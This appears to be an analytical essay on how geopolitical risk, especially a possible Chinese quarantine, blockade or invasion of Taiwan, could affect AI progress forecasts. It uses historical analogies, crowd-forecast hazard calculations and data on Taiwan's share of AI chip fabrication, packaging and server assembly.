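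The government was the only customer for a Mars mission, so cost and demand are difficult to separate from politics in the president's decision not to pay for one. NASA's share of federal spending fell from a peak of more than 4% in 1966 to about 1% by the mid-1970s. AI companies have private customers and investors, so a cut in one government's budget would threaten them much less.

The technology may not have been ready either. In 1969 no astronaut had spent more than two weeks in space, and a round trip to Mars takes well over a year. The early dates were conditional on the government continuing to spend as it had on Apollo, and it stopped spending at that level before anyone could test the engineering.

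### Progress that continued through wars

Computing is a counterexample. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compared 253 computing devices by the cost of performing standard calculations. From 1945 to 1980, the cost of a computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 37% a year, halving about every 22 months. After 1980 it fell at 64% a year, halving about every 13 months. Those decades included wars in Korea and Vietnam, two oil crises and several recessions. The only slow period was the 1970s, when the rate was 22%, and Nordhaus could not explain why.

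This record does not extend back through the Depression and the two world wars. Before the 1940s, computing improved by only about 3% a year. The biggest change in the trend was a sharp acceleration around 1944, during World War II, although the early data are crude and a statistical test cannot distinguish 1944 from the years next to it. The timing does not prove that the war caused the acceleration, since electronic machines were replacing mechanical ones at about the same time.

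The smooth progress after 1945 is weak evidence about the effects of a war over Taiwan. Nordhaus remarks that the growth of recent decades took place "in the world's most stable country". The period's wars were fought far from the leading computer factories and did not stop their deliveries. They show that a technology can keep improving while its country is at war, but they are little help in predicting what happens when a war cuts off the main source of an essential part.

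### When war speeds research up

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) provides stronger evidence that a war can speed technology up. It studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which the US government set up to fund military research during the Second World War. The OSRD spent more than $9 billion in 2022 money on work including radar, mass-produced penicillin and atomic fission. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

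Gross and Sampat collected all 2,254 OSRD contracts and matched the resulting patents to places and technologies. They compared clusters, where a cluster is one technology in one county, from 1930 to 1970. The question was whether patenting later grew faster in clusters where OSRD had funded a larger share of wartime patents. Their main equation is, in simplified form,

ln(*P*<sub>*ict*</sub>) = *β*<sub>*t*</sub> × ln(*R*<sub>*ic*</sub>) + *α*<sub>*ic*</sub> + *δ*<sub>*t*</sub> + error,

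where *P* is the number of patents in county *i*, technology *c* and year *t*, and *R* is the share of the cluster's patents between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD funded. The term *α* removes lasting differences between clusters, and *δ* removes changes that affected all of them in the same year. What remains, *β*, measures how strongly growth since 1930 depended on OSRD funding.

Clusters grew at about the same rate before 1940, regardless of how much funding they would later receive, but diverged afterwards. Doubling the OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than clusters with no funding.

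OSRD might have chosen places and technologies that were about to grow quickly anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects for their immediate military use, with little thought to postwar civilian demand. The similar growth before 1940 supports their argument, although it cannot rule out every other wartime influence.

The method measures gaps between clusters, which is a more serious limit for a forecaster. If a physicist moved from Ohio to Massachusetts, the gap would widen even if the country produced no more inventions. Gross and Sampat also find that after the war American patenting pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, which suggests a real national gain. But their foreign data cover Britain and France, which the war damaged far more than the United States, so the comparison may overstate the funding's effect.

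The gains also took time. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where OSRD concentrated its radar research, communications patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back to its old level, but by 1965 it was more than ten times the level of the 1930s. A forecast covering only the five years after the war would have missed most of the lasting effect.

During World War II, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rocketry, which it regarded as a weapon for future wars. If a modern government moved AI researchers to military work, some AI capabilities could likewise advance sooner and others later.

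### Arguing the sign for each input

The same kind of event can raise an input to a forecast in one case and lower it in another. Gross and Sampat note that the First World War disrupted research by drawing scientists out of their laboratories. In the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid universities and companies to do military research themselves, which kept many scientists in laboratories. A forecaster who knew only that a major war was coming could not have said whether research would gain or lose, because that depended on how the government chose to use its scientists.

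One event can also affect two inputs in opposite ways. The oil crisis of 1973 made electricity from oil more expensive, which should have helped nuclear power. A NASA report, *Power Produced by Nuclear Fission Reactors* (1974), cites an estimate that nuclear energy would equal or exceed fossil fuels as a source of power by 2000. But growth in electricity demand slowed sharply from 1974, probably in part because energy had become more expensive, and utilities needed fewer new plants of any kind. In 1993 nuclear power supplied 21% of US electricity.

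Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies what makes forecasters accurate, advises them to look for "clashing causal forces" in each problem (reported in Dardaman and Gupta, *Asking Better Questions*, 2023). For AI, this means considering each input separately. A war over Taiwan would almost certainly reduce the supply of new chips. It might also lead governments to spend far more on AI, and to either relax safety rules for military projects or take control of the leading laboratories. The forecaster needs to estimate the direction, size and duration of each effect, and give a reason for each estimate.

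The effects do not simply add up, because an increase in one input may not make up for a loss in another. OSRD's money produced results partly because American laboratories and factories were intact. A government that doubled its AI budget during a blockade might find few extra chips to buy. The extra money would help most if AI progress were limited by algorithms rather than compute.

If the direction of the effect is still uncertain, the forecaster can give each direction a probability. Suppose a political change has a 60% chance of delaying AGI by a year and a 40% chance of bringing it forward by eighteen months. The expected delay is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5, which is zero, so a forecaster who looked only at the average would leave the change out. But someone who has to prepare safety rules before AGI arrives would want to know that there is a 40% chance of having eighteen months less to do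 it.

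## Estimating the chance of a conflict over Taiwan

China could act against Taiwan at three levels of force. In a quarantine, Chinese ships inspect or divert cargo vessels under a claim of law enforcement. In a blockade, the Chinese military cuts off trade by force, and in an invasion it lands troops. A quarantine might end within weeks and let most chips leave the island. A blockade could stop nearly all deliveries, and an invasion could also destroy the factories. A forecaster needs a separate probability for each level, because a single probability of "conflict" would cover very different losses of chips.

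The levels overlap, so forecasters should not add their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance over five years to a quarantine or anything worse, 10% to a blockade or anything worse, and 5% to an invasion. The chance that China goes no further than a quarantine is 10%, and the chance that it blockades the island without invading is 5%. Adding the three original figures would give 35%, which counts the chance of an invasion three times.

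Some actions fit none of these levels. Improve the News' *Will there be a cross-strait Taiwan military crisis* (2026), a collection of quotations, includes an April statement that lists missile strikes and the seizure of Taiwan's small outlying islands as separate options. Whether these count depends on the question's wording. According to a comment on Manifold, Metaculus counts an invasion only if China deploys at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan in order to bring the main island under its rule. Seizing a small island near the Chinese coast would apparently not count, though it could easily frighten shipping companies and investors.

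### What governments have said

The most prominent recent judgment is in the Annual Threat Assessment that the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March. The agencies assess that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. They add that Chinese officials recognise that an amphibious landing would be extremely challenging and could well fail, especially if the United States intervened.

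This is good evidence against a scheduled attack in 2027, but it doesn't give a probability. The agencies describe current plans, which Beijing can change, and their assessment mainly covers the next year. They also give no comparable judgment about a blockade. A critic in The National Interest (2026) complains that the agencies hedge on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis.

US intelligence agencies say that in 2026 Beijing will "probably" keep working to create the conditions for unification without a conflict. Their analysts normally use that word for a likelihood of 55–80%. The remaining 20–45% includes the possibility that China eases its pressure on Taiwan, so it is not an estimate of the chance of war.

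The March judgment surprised many people because 2027 had become widely associated with an invasion of Taiwan. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), the judgment contradicts a widespread interpretation of remarks by former CIA director William Burns, who had said that Xi Jinping wanted his army to be ready to invade by 2027. Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that the Pentagon said in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by that year. All three statements are compatible, because China can prepare for an invasion without having decided to launch one.

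Chinese officials give no date. AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026) reports that Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to the American assessment by calling Taiwan an internal affair. Beijing publicly insists that "national rejuvenation" by 2049 requires unification, but that deadline is too distant to be much help in forecasting the next ten years.

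Taiwanese and American officials have sometimes been more specific. Improve the News' *Will China invade Taiwan* quotes Joseph Wu, then Taiwan's foreign minister, who in January 2023 called 2027 a year to watch, and the American admiral Philip Davidson, who said in 2021 that the threat would be "manifest" within six years. Both statements are too vague to score. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the research funder Open Philanthropy, identifies such wording as one reason it is hard to learn from old forecasts.

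### Putting the estimates on one scale

Crowd forecasts do come with numbers, but their deadlines differ. A 10% chance over two years implies a higher risk than a 15% chance over ten. To compare them, a forecaster can convert each to an annual hazard. If *P* is the probability over *n* years and the hazard is constant, then

*h* = −ln(1 − *P*) / *n*.

For example, a 14% chance over five years gives *h* = −ln(0.86) / 5, or about 0.03 a year. Over ten years the same hazard gives 1 − *e*<sup>−0.30</sup>, or about 26%.

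The period *n* runs from the date of the forecast to the deadline, so a forecast without a date can't be converted to a hazard. The Manifold comments also cite another group's 43% chance that China attempts an invasion by 2030, with individual answers from 20% to 70%. That estimate can't be converted without its date, but the range shows how widely forecasters disagree.

The main public forecast is a Metaculus question, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, which the user casens opened in 2022. It has several deadlines, each at the start of a listed year. The other invasion estimate below comes from Polymarket, where people bet real money. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, which tracks the market, recorded its price in July 2026.

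| Forecasters | Date of estimate | Event | Probability | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | Invasion before 2030 | 25% | 5.8% |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | Invasion before 2028 | 15% | 7.1% |
| Metaculus | 18 November 2025 | Invasion before 2028 | 10% | 5.0% |
| Polymarket | 29 July 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 13% | 9.8% |
| Metaculus | 18 November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 12.4% |
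| Metaculus | 18 November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2035 | 70% | 13.2% |

Early in 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. For the 2028 deadline, the forecast on casens's question fell from 15% that September to 10% in November. If the monthly risk had stayed constant, the shorter time remaining would have lowered the forecast only to about 14%. Most of the fall was therefore a change of opinion, and it came before the American assessment.

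Polymarket's later figure implies about twice the hazard. Traders may have seen more danger in 2026, but the way the market works could also explain much of the difference. When a bet on an invasion costs 13 cents, a bet against it costs 87 cents and pays a dollar after seventeen months if it wins. Unless the platform pays interest, a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would want at least a 92% chance of winning. Such traders have no reason to push the price down unless they think the chance of an invasion is below 8%. An 8% chance would imply a hazard of about 6% a year, close to the Metaculus figure. Trading was also thin, at about $16,000 in a day.

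The blockade figures are the most important for chip supply and also the weakest. Only 90 people had contributed to them, compared with 886 for the invasion question, and the figures did not change in autumn 2025, when the invasion estimate fell by a third. A 12% annual chance of a blockade is hard to rule out from history alone. Even if that had been the chance every year since 2016, there would have been a roughly 30% chance of ten years without one. But because there were so few forecasters, the estimates deserve less weight than their precise percentages suggest.

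History gives a much lower starting point. The People's Republic did not invade Taiwan's main island in any of the 76 years from 1950 to 2025. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened before, gives 1 / (76 + 2), or about 1.3% a year. This probably understates the present risk. According to an analysis for Australia's Lowy Institute, China has not invaded because it lacked both the ability and the desire. Its armed forces are far more capable now than they were for most of that period.

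A reasonable range for the next decade is therefore 1–5% a year for an invasion and perhaps 2–12% a year for a blockade or anything worse. The low ends are close to the historical record, and the high ends follow the Metaculus crowd. Over ten years, that is 10–39% for an invasion and 18–70% for a blockade or worse. These forecasts include no comparable public estimate for a quarantine, so a forecaster has to judge how often China would stop there. A quarantine is easier to start and to abandon than a blockade, but that doesn't prove China would choose it first.

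### Why the hazard may change from year to year

The risk of a conflict over Taiwan probably varies from year to year, though a constant hazard is convenient to assume. The US agencies expect Beijing to consider its army's readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene, all of which can change, sometimes after a single election.

In January 2026 the Communist Party accused Zhang Youxia, China's highest-ranking general, of serious violations of discipline. In *Where There Is No Will*, a brief for the Estonian defence institute ICDS, Hõbepappel (2026) notes that this left only Xi and one other man on the commission that commands the armed forces. He argues that such a commission is unlikely to start a war. The army also hasn't adopted the joint training it would need for a successful blockade or landing, and political developments in Taiwan have made an attack seem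 less urgent to Beijing. He therefore doubts that war will come in 2027 or 2028, or perhaps even in 2029.

Hõbepappel also considers the opposite explanation. Xi may have removed Zhang because the general thought an early attack was infeasible and preferred to be ready by 2035. In that case, the purge removed an obstacle to war. But even a determined leader would need time to train the forces, so the lack of joint training is stronger evidence of low risk in the next year or two than of low risk in the 2030s.

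A forecaster can represent this view by giving each year its own hazard. Suppose the hazard is 1% in 2027 and 2028, 3% in 2029, and 5% in 2030 and 2031. These add up to 0.15, which gives a 14% chance of war over the five years, the same as a constant 3% hazard. But the chance by the end of 2028 is only 2%, compared with 6% at the constant rate. Someone who expects AGI at the end of 2028 and uses the five-year average would overestimate the risk of a war before AGI threefold.

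If a crowd has answered for several deadlines, its expectations about timing can be recovered from the differences. For two deadlines *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, with probabilities *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub>, the average hazard between them is

*h* = [ln(1 − *P*<sub>1</sub>) − ln(1 − *P*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>).

An undated copy of the invasion question, Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022), appears to show crowd estimates of 5% before 2026, 20% before 2028, 30% before 2030 and 41% before 2035. The implied hazard, which can be calculated without the forecast's date, is 8.6% a year in 2026–27, 6.7% in 2028–29 and 3.4% from 2030 to 2034. Those forecasters evidently expected the danger to peak around the widely cited date of 2027. Their estimates are now too old to use, but they show how far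 a constant rate can differ from a crowd's forecast.

A forecaster who is unsure of the annual hazard should lower their estimate slightly after a peaceful decade, provided that nothing else has changed. Suppose they think the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. After ten years without an invasion, the chance that it is 5% falls from 50% to 40%, so the expected hazard falls from 3% to 2.6%.

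### How well such forecasts have done

Philip Tetlock's project Expert Political Judgment tested specialists mostly on events one to five years away. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. On questions such as changes of leader or policy, they also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past rates. Accuracy fell as events became more distant. Many later accounts exaggerated these findings by saying that experts were no better than chance, which the project did not show.

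The 2023 study followed up a small set of longer forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Some were about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Others, made only in 1997, covered 40 possible changes to national borders by secession, force or negotiation, including one involving China and Taiwan. Nine of the 40 changes had happened by 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

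| Topic | Specialists' average score | Others' average score |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Forecasters who knew the subject did better than those who didn't on nuclear weapons, but on borders the small difference between them was not statistically significant. Errors also grew about two and a half times as fast with each extra year for borders as for nuclear weapons. Still, both groups did better on borders than a rule that assigned every case the average rate of change, even though that rule used rates nobody could have known in 1997. This is modest evidence that people can judge which borders are in danger decades ahead.

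The study is a much weaker guide to a yearly hazard of a few percent. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and the organisers told them to round any chance below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. An expert who put the risk of war over Taiwan at 4% over five years and one who thought it impossible would both have answered zero. We therefore can't tell from the data whether people can distinguish a hazard of 1% from one of 3%, as an AI forecast requires.

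Participants also tended to let risk grow too slowly over time. If the yearly risk stays constant, someone who gives an event a 10% chance over five years should give it 19% over ten and 41% over twenty-five. Most people who started at 10% or higher gave longer-term forecasts below what a constant risk implies. Some may have expected the danger to fade, but Tetlock and colleagues think that explanation fits 1997–2022 poorly. On average the border forecasts were too low, although the shortfall was statistically clear only at five years. Asking a forecaster for a yearly risk and calculating the ten-year figure is safer than accepting an intuitive ten-year answer.

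Averaging answers helped, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead. On border questions, the non-specialists' average was slightly better than the specialists'. That supports using a crowd's forecast for Taiwan, or averaging several informed estimates, instead of relying on one China expert.

Only 34 forecasters, nine of them specialists, answered the border questions behind these findings, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also say they chose slow-moving subjects in a calm period to give forecasters a fair chance. A peaceful union with China would have counted as a border change but a blockade would not, so even a perfect score on the Taiwan question would be little evidence that forecasters can predict blockades.

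For a rare catastrophe, they recommend a different scoring rule, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives a war a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and the war happens. Under squared error, where higher is worse, the forecasters score 0.81 and 0.98, which are almost equally bad. Under the logarithmic rule they score 2.3 and 4.6, so the forecaster who nearly dismissed the war gets a much worse score.

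Prediction markets have made some conspicuous mistakes, though about elections, not wars. According to The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test*, in 2026 they gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80% chance of winning Brazil's presidency and Francesca Hong a 95% chance of winning a Wisconsin primary, and both lost. A well-calibrated market should miss one in five of its 80% forecasts, so a few failures chosen afterwards don't prove that its odds are biased, but they show why forecasters should not treat a market price as a measured fact.

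### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island from attack. An attack might hurt China's own economy by interrupting chip supplies it still needs, and American dependence on Taiwanese chips might give the United States a stronger reason to defend the island. These arguments are independent, so even if China stopped needing the chips, American dependence on them could still discourage an attack.

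The US agencies' judgment gives the idea some indirect support. They expect a war to disrupt technology supply chains, and say that a long war with the United States could impose unprecedented costs on China as well. They also expect Beijing to weigh the chance of American intervention. If chips make intervention more likely, they can affect Beijing's decision even when no Chinese leader is thinking about chips.

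Others, including Sherry Hsiao, doubt that economic considerations such as chips drive Beijing's choice. The US agencies name only military and political considerations, which is consistent with her view, though they do not claim that their list is complete.

It is also hard to credit chips with keeping the peace, because China did not invade Taiwan's main island in the nearly four decades between the founding of the People's Republic and the founding of TSMC in 1987. Other factors must have prevented an invasion then, such as China's weak navy and American protection. Chips may have helped deter China since, but we can't tell how much from the lack of an invasion alone.

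A better test would be whether conflict becomes more likely as China's dependence falls. The US agencies say China is accelerating efforts to reduce its reliance on the United States for semiconductors and AI, and the ban on foreign foundries that Chinese regulators are considering would reduce its reliance on Taiwan. If dependence has been holding Beijing back, the chance of conflict should rise as it declines. If Hsiao is right, the decline should have little effect. But even a rise in tension would not settle the dispute, because China's military is improving over the same years and that could also explain the rise.

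The shield should deter a quarantine less than it deters an invasion or a complete blockade. In a quarantine, China could let most chip shipments pass while inspecting other cargo, which would put pressure on Taiwan's government without doing as much damage to China's own economy. A forecaster who believes in the shield should therefore lower the probability of an invasion or a complete blockade, and might even raise the probability of a quarantine, because it gives Beijing a less damaging alternative.

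### Whether the AI race changes the odds

As AI becomes more important, an interruption to Taiwan's chip exports would do more harm to both the United States and China. This strengthens the deterrent against a Chinese attack if China needs the exports too, and if Washington becomes more willing to fight for them. Beijing may also prefer to wait while its own chip industry develops. The US agencies say that China values a stable economic relationship with the United States and will reduce tension when doing so buys time to strengthen its position. If China is waiting for this reason, a conflict would be less likely now but could become more likely later.

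The AI race could also make an attack more attractive. If American companies depend on Taiwan more than Chinese companies do, a blockade would hurt the United States more, and Chinese leaders who feared losing the race might accept large losses to stop a rival's AI project. This would raise the near-term chance of an attack only if those leaders believed that AI would determine the balance of power and that a blockade would slow American developers in time. Older motives, such as Xi's wish to achieve unification in his lifetime, don't depend on either belief.

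These arguments point in opposite directions, so the AI race alone is a poor reason to move far from the estimates above. To see how much the disagreement could matter, suppose the hazard of invasion is 3% a year for five years, then rises by half to 4.5% as China's dependence on Taiwanese chips falls. The ten-year chance of invasion would be 31%, compared with 26% if the hazard stayed at 3%. That difference is worth including, but it is much smaller than the 10–39% range that comes from uncertainty about the hazard itself.

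## Measuring how much AI computing depends on Taiwan

After estimating the chance of a blockade, a forecaster has to estimate how many new AI chips it would stop. A new AI server depends on three steps: processor fabrication, advanced packaging, and server assembly.

Let *f*, *p* and *a* be the shares of the world's fabrication, advanced packaging and server assembly that take place outside Taiwan. Without Taiwan, supply can't exceed the smallest of the three:

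surviving share ≤ min(*f*, *p*, *a*).

Suppose plants outside Taiwan fabricate 15% of AI processors, package 5% and assemble 60% of the servers. If Taiwan's production stopped, supply would fall to at most 5% of normal. Averaging the three shares would give an estimate of 27%, which is more than five times too high.

### What the "90%" measures

Some writers apply the figure of "over 90%" to Taiwan and others to TSMC. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) does both, while *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) applies it only to TSMC. The difference hardly mattered while TSMC made all its advanced chips in Taiwan. The company now makes some in Arizona, and these count toward TSMC's share but not Taiwan's.

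"Most advanced" is also vague. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. A narrow definition covers only the newest chips, which TSMC makes almost entirely in Taiwan, according to Mint's *No more wafers*. A broader one includes older plants in other countries. Taipei Times (2023) and van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* report several definitions that the research firm TrendForce used in 2023. The OECD's *The chip landscape* instead measures how many wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) each country's plants can process.

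| Measure | Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 2nm chips | December 2026 | Nearly all made in Taiwan | Mint |
| World's leading-edge chips | December 2026 | Over 90% made by TSMC | Mint |
| Capacity that uses extreme-ultraviolet light | Late 2023 | 80% in Taiwan | van Gerven |
| Capacity for 7nm, 5nm and 3nm chips | May 2023 | 80% in Taiwan | Taipei Times |
| Capacity at 16/14nm and below | Late 2023 | 68% in Taiwan | van Gerven |
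| Capacity for processors and other logic chips below 20nm | September 2025 | At most 56% in Taiwan | Calculated from OECD data |
| All foundry capacity | Late 2023 | About 46% in Taiwan | van Gerven |

According to OECD data, Taiwan has capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month below 20nm, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. Taiwan has 56% of the combined capacity of these three, but its share of world capacity is lower because South Korea and other countries also make such chips. TrendForce expects Taiwan's share of advanced capacity to fall to about 55% by 2030, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). Changing the definition of advanced capacity can therefore lower Taiwan's percentage as much as several years of factory building.

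The chipmaking capacity most relevant to AI uses extreme-ultraviolet light, since the OECD lists AI accelerators among the products of 3nm to 5nm plants, but it includes plants with few AI customers. TSMC makes all of Nvidia's graphics processors, including its AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, claimed in October 2026 that every AI customer works with the company (NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026)). A reasonable estimate is that Taiwan fabricates 85–95% of the world's AI processors, measured by computing power, allowing for one working plant in Arizona and for China's own chips. This range is a judgment because the same plants also make chips for phones and ordinary servers.

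### Packaging and server assembly

Arizona currently adds little to the supply that would survive a blockade, because TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that TSMC flew some of its first Arizona-made Nvidia GB300 processors to Taiwan in July 2026. During a blockade, such processors could pile up in Phoenix.

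Packaging capacity is scarce even in peacetime. TSMC's Wei told investors in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the shortage was limiting his customers' growth, and demand still exceeded capacity in October. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) finds that the excess work is going to companies such as ASE. But ASE is also Taiwanese, so using it spreads the work among more suppliers without necessarily moving it out of Taiwan.

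Intel has its own packaging method, called EMIB, and Wei welcomed the extra capacity. But customers can't switch quickly, because a processor designed around TSMC's packaging would usually need a new package design and new tests. Taiwan's share of packaging for AI accelerators is probably around 90% or more.

Taiwan's share of server assembly is much less certain. Foxconn, Nvidia's largest server maker, is Taiwanese, as The Telegraph India notes, and Nvidia expects to spend about $150 billion a year in Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 150 Taiwanese partners behind Nvidia's Vera Rubin system and names Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec as suppliers for AMD's rival system, Helios. These figures mostly measure dependence on Taiwanese companies, some of which also assemble servers in Mexico and the United States. Nvidia's spending also includes chips and packaging. Assembly is the easiest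 of the three steps to move, because it doesn't need lithography machines or a chip plant's clean rooms.

### What works outside Taiwan at the end of 2026

TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, where it would have ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Only one of the ten chip plants is producing. The dates below also draw on Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and Jacobs's *Apple is quietly assembling a US chip supply chain*.

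| Plant in Arizona | Generation or task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first | 4nm and 5nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC, second | 3nm | Installing equipment; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, third | 2nm | Under construction; equipment due in September 2027 |
| TSMC, fourth | Advanced chips | Early construction |
| TSMC, fifth | Advanced chips | Ground broken on 4 December |
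| Amkor, first | Advanced packaging | Under development; due to open in 2027 |

In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging company, announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. Once Amkor can package AI accelerators in volume, the Arizona chip plants will offer much more protection against a blockade.

Arizona's reported output is hard to convert into AI compute. Apple expects to receive more than 100 million chips from the site in 2026, but a phone chip is far smaller than an AI accelerator. If each Apple chip measured about 100 square millimetres and a wafer yielded 600 good ones, Apple would need about 14,000 wafers a month, or fewer if its chips were smaller. Jacobs estimates that TSMC produces more than 100,000 wafers a month in Taiwan.

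Arizona also makes older generations of chips. TSMC said in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it makes its newest generation in Taiwan first because production has to stay close to research and development. It began making 3nm chips in late 2022, so Arizona will start almost five years later if its second plant opens on time. The third plant could start in 2028 if it takes as long to equip as the second, but Jacobs does not expect 2nm production there until around 2030.

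Later plants are less certain. When analysts asked for a timetable for the latest $100 billion, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and customers. TSMC is also considering a $22.6 billion plant in Texas, and has told officials there that a property-tax reduction would be the deciding factor (The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026)). Forecasts should not yet include any capacity from that plant.

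Samsung and Intel are the only other companies that make leading-edge chips. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that Samsung is investing about $45 billion in two plants in Taylor, Texas, with Tesla as the first major customer. Intel is expanding in Arizona and has announced a campus in Ohio that could cost $100 billion. Intel plants account for much of the OECD's figure for the United States, but they have mostly made Intel's own processors. These plants would be useful in a crisis, but they are not spare capacity for Nvidia.

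Taiwan is also adding capacity, with TSMC building 13 chip and packaging plants there over the next several years. In the OECD's figures, planned and unfinished plants below 20nm would add 0.62 million wafers a month in the United States and 0.47 million in Taiwan. If all of them open, Taiwan's share of the two countries' combined capacity will fall from 65% to 58%. TSMC's own plans could cause a larger shift. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) reports that about 30% of the company's capacity at 2nm and below could be in the United States by 2030. Forecasters should therefore assume that AI computing would depend less on Taiwan during a blockade in 2030 than during one in 2027, but still heavily.

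### Tariffs and subsidies

The US government has used subsidies and threats to get chip plants built in the US. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, it awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. The grants equal only 2.5% of the $265 billion TSMC now plans to invest, although officials awarded them for an earlier plan to build three plants. The government also took a 10% stake in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion of promised CHIPS money.

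Before taking the stake in Intel, the Trump administration had announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods and left the rate for chips to later negotiations. Jacobs reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told companies to buy half their chips from American plants or face a 100% tariff on imports that did not comply. Under a later trade arrangement, Taiwanese chip companies can avoid some tariffs by committing to produce in the United States. Taiwan pledged $250 billion in credit guarantees, and its companies promised about $150 billion more in American investment.

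It is hard to know how many plants these measures led to. TSMC attributes its expansion abroad mainly to demand for local supply from customers, most of them American, and partly to government help. It expects the overseas plants to cut its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. A company threatened with tariffs has reason to emphasize its customers' wishes, but large American buyers also have their own reasons to want a second location.

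Political targets are a poor guide to future capacity. Donald Trump says he expects the United States to have 50% of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. TrendForce expects it to have 28% of advanced capacity by 2030. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations points to shortages of labour and water, and doubts that American plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage. Tariffs can make American plants more profitable, but they do little to shorten the time needed to build and equip them.

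### Why an undamaged plant could stop

Even an undamaged chip plant has to stop when any essential input runs out. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, and its chip plants also need specialised chemicals and gases, many of them imported.

TSMC says it buys gases such as helium and hydrogen from several regions and keeps safety stocks. Buying from several regions is good protection against an accident or a war in one of them, but it helps much less if no ship can reach Taiwan. TSMC would then have only its stocks to rely on.

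Chipmaking machines also need spare parts and skilled maintenance. ASML's lithography machines contain parts that a Taiwanese workshop can't easily copy, and foreign engineers might leave during a crisis. If China occupied Taiwan, the Dutch or American government could stop equipment makers from supplying parts or remote support. The plants might then produce few usable chips even if they were undamaged.

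Chip production in Arizona could also fall. The first plant there uses a process that its staff have run since 2024, so it could probably continue for some time without help from Taiwan. Plants that are still starting up would have more trouble, because they need experienced engineers and frequent adjustments. Whether a forecast can count Arizona's full planned output as safe depends on how much of that support comes from Taiwan.

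### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The 2026 war with Iran tested one of these weaknesses. Iran effectively stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and its drones hit Qatar's main site for liquefied natural gas (LNG), according to Domino Theory's *The price of Taiwan's energy dependence*. Qatar supplied about a third of Taiwan's LNG, according to the Atlantic Council. LNG had fuelled over half of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and reserves covered only eight to eleven days.

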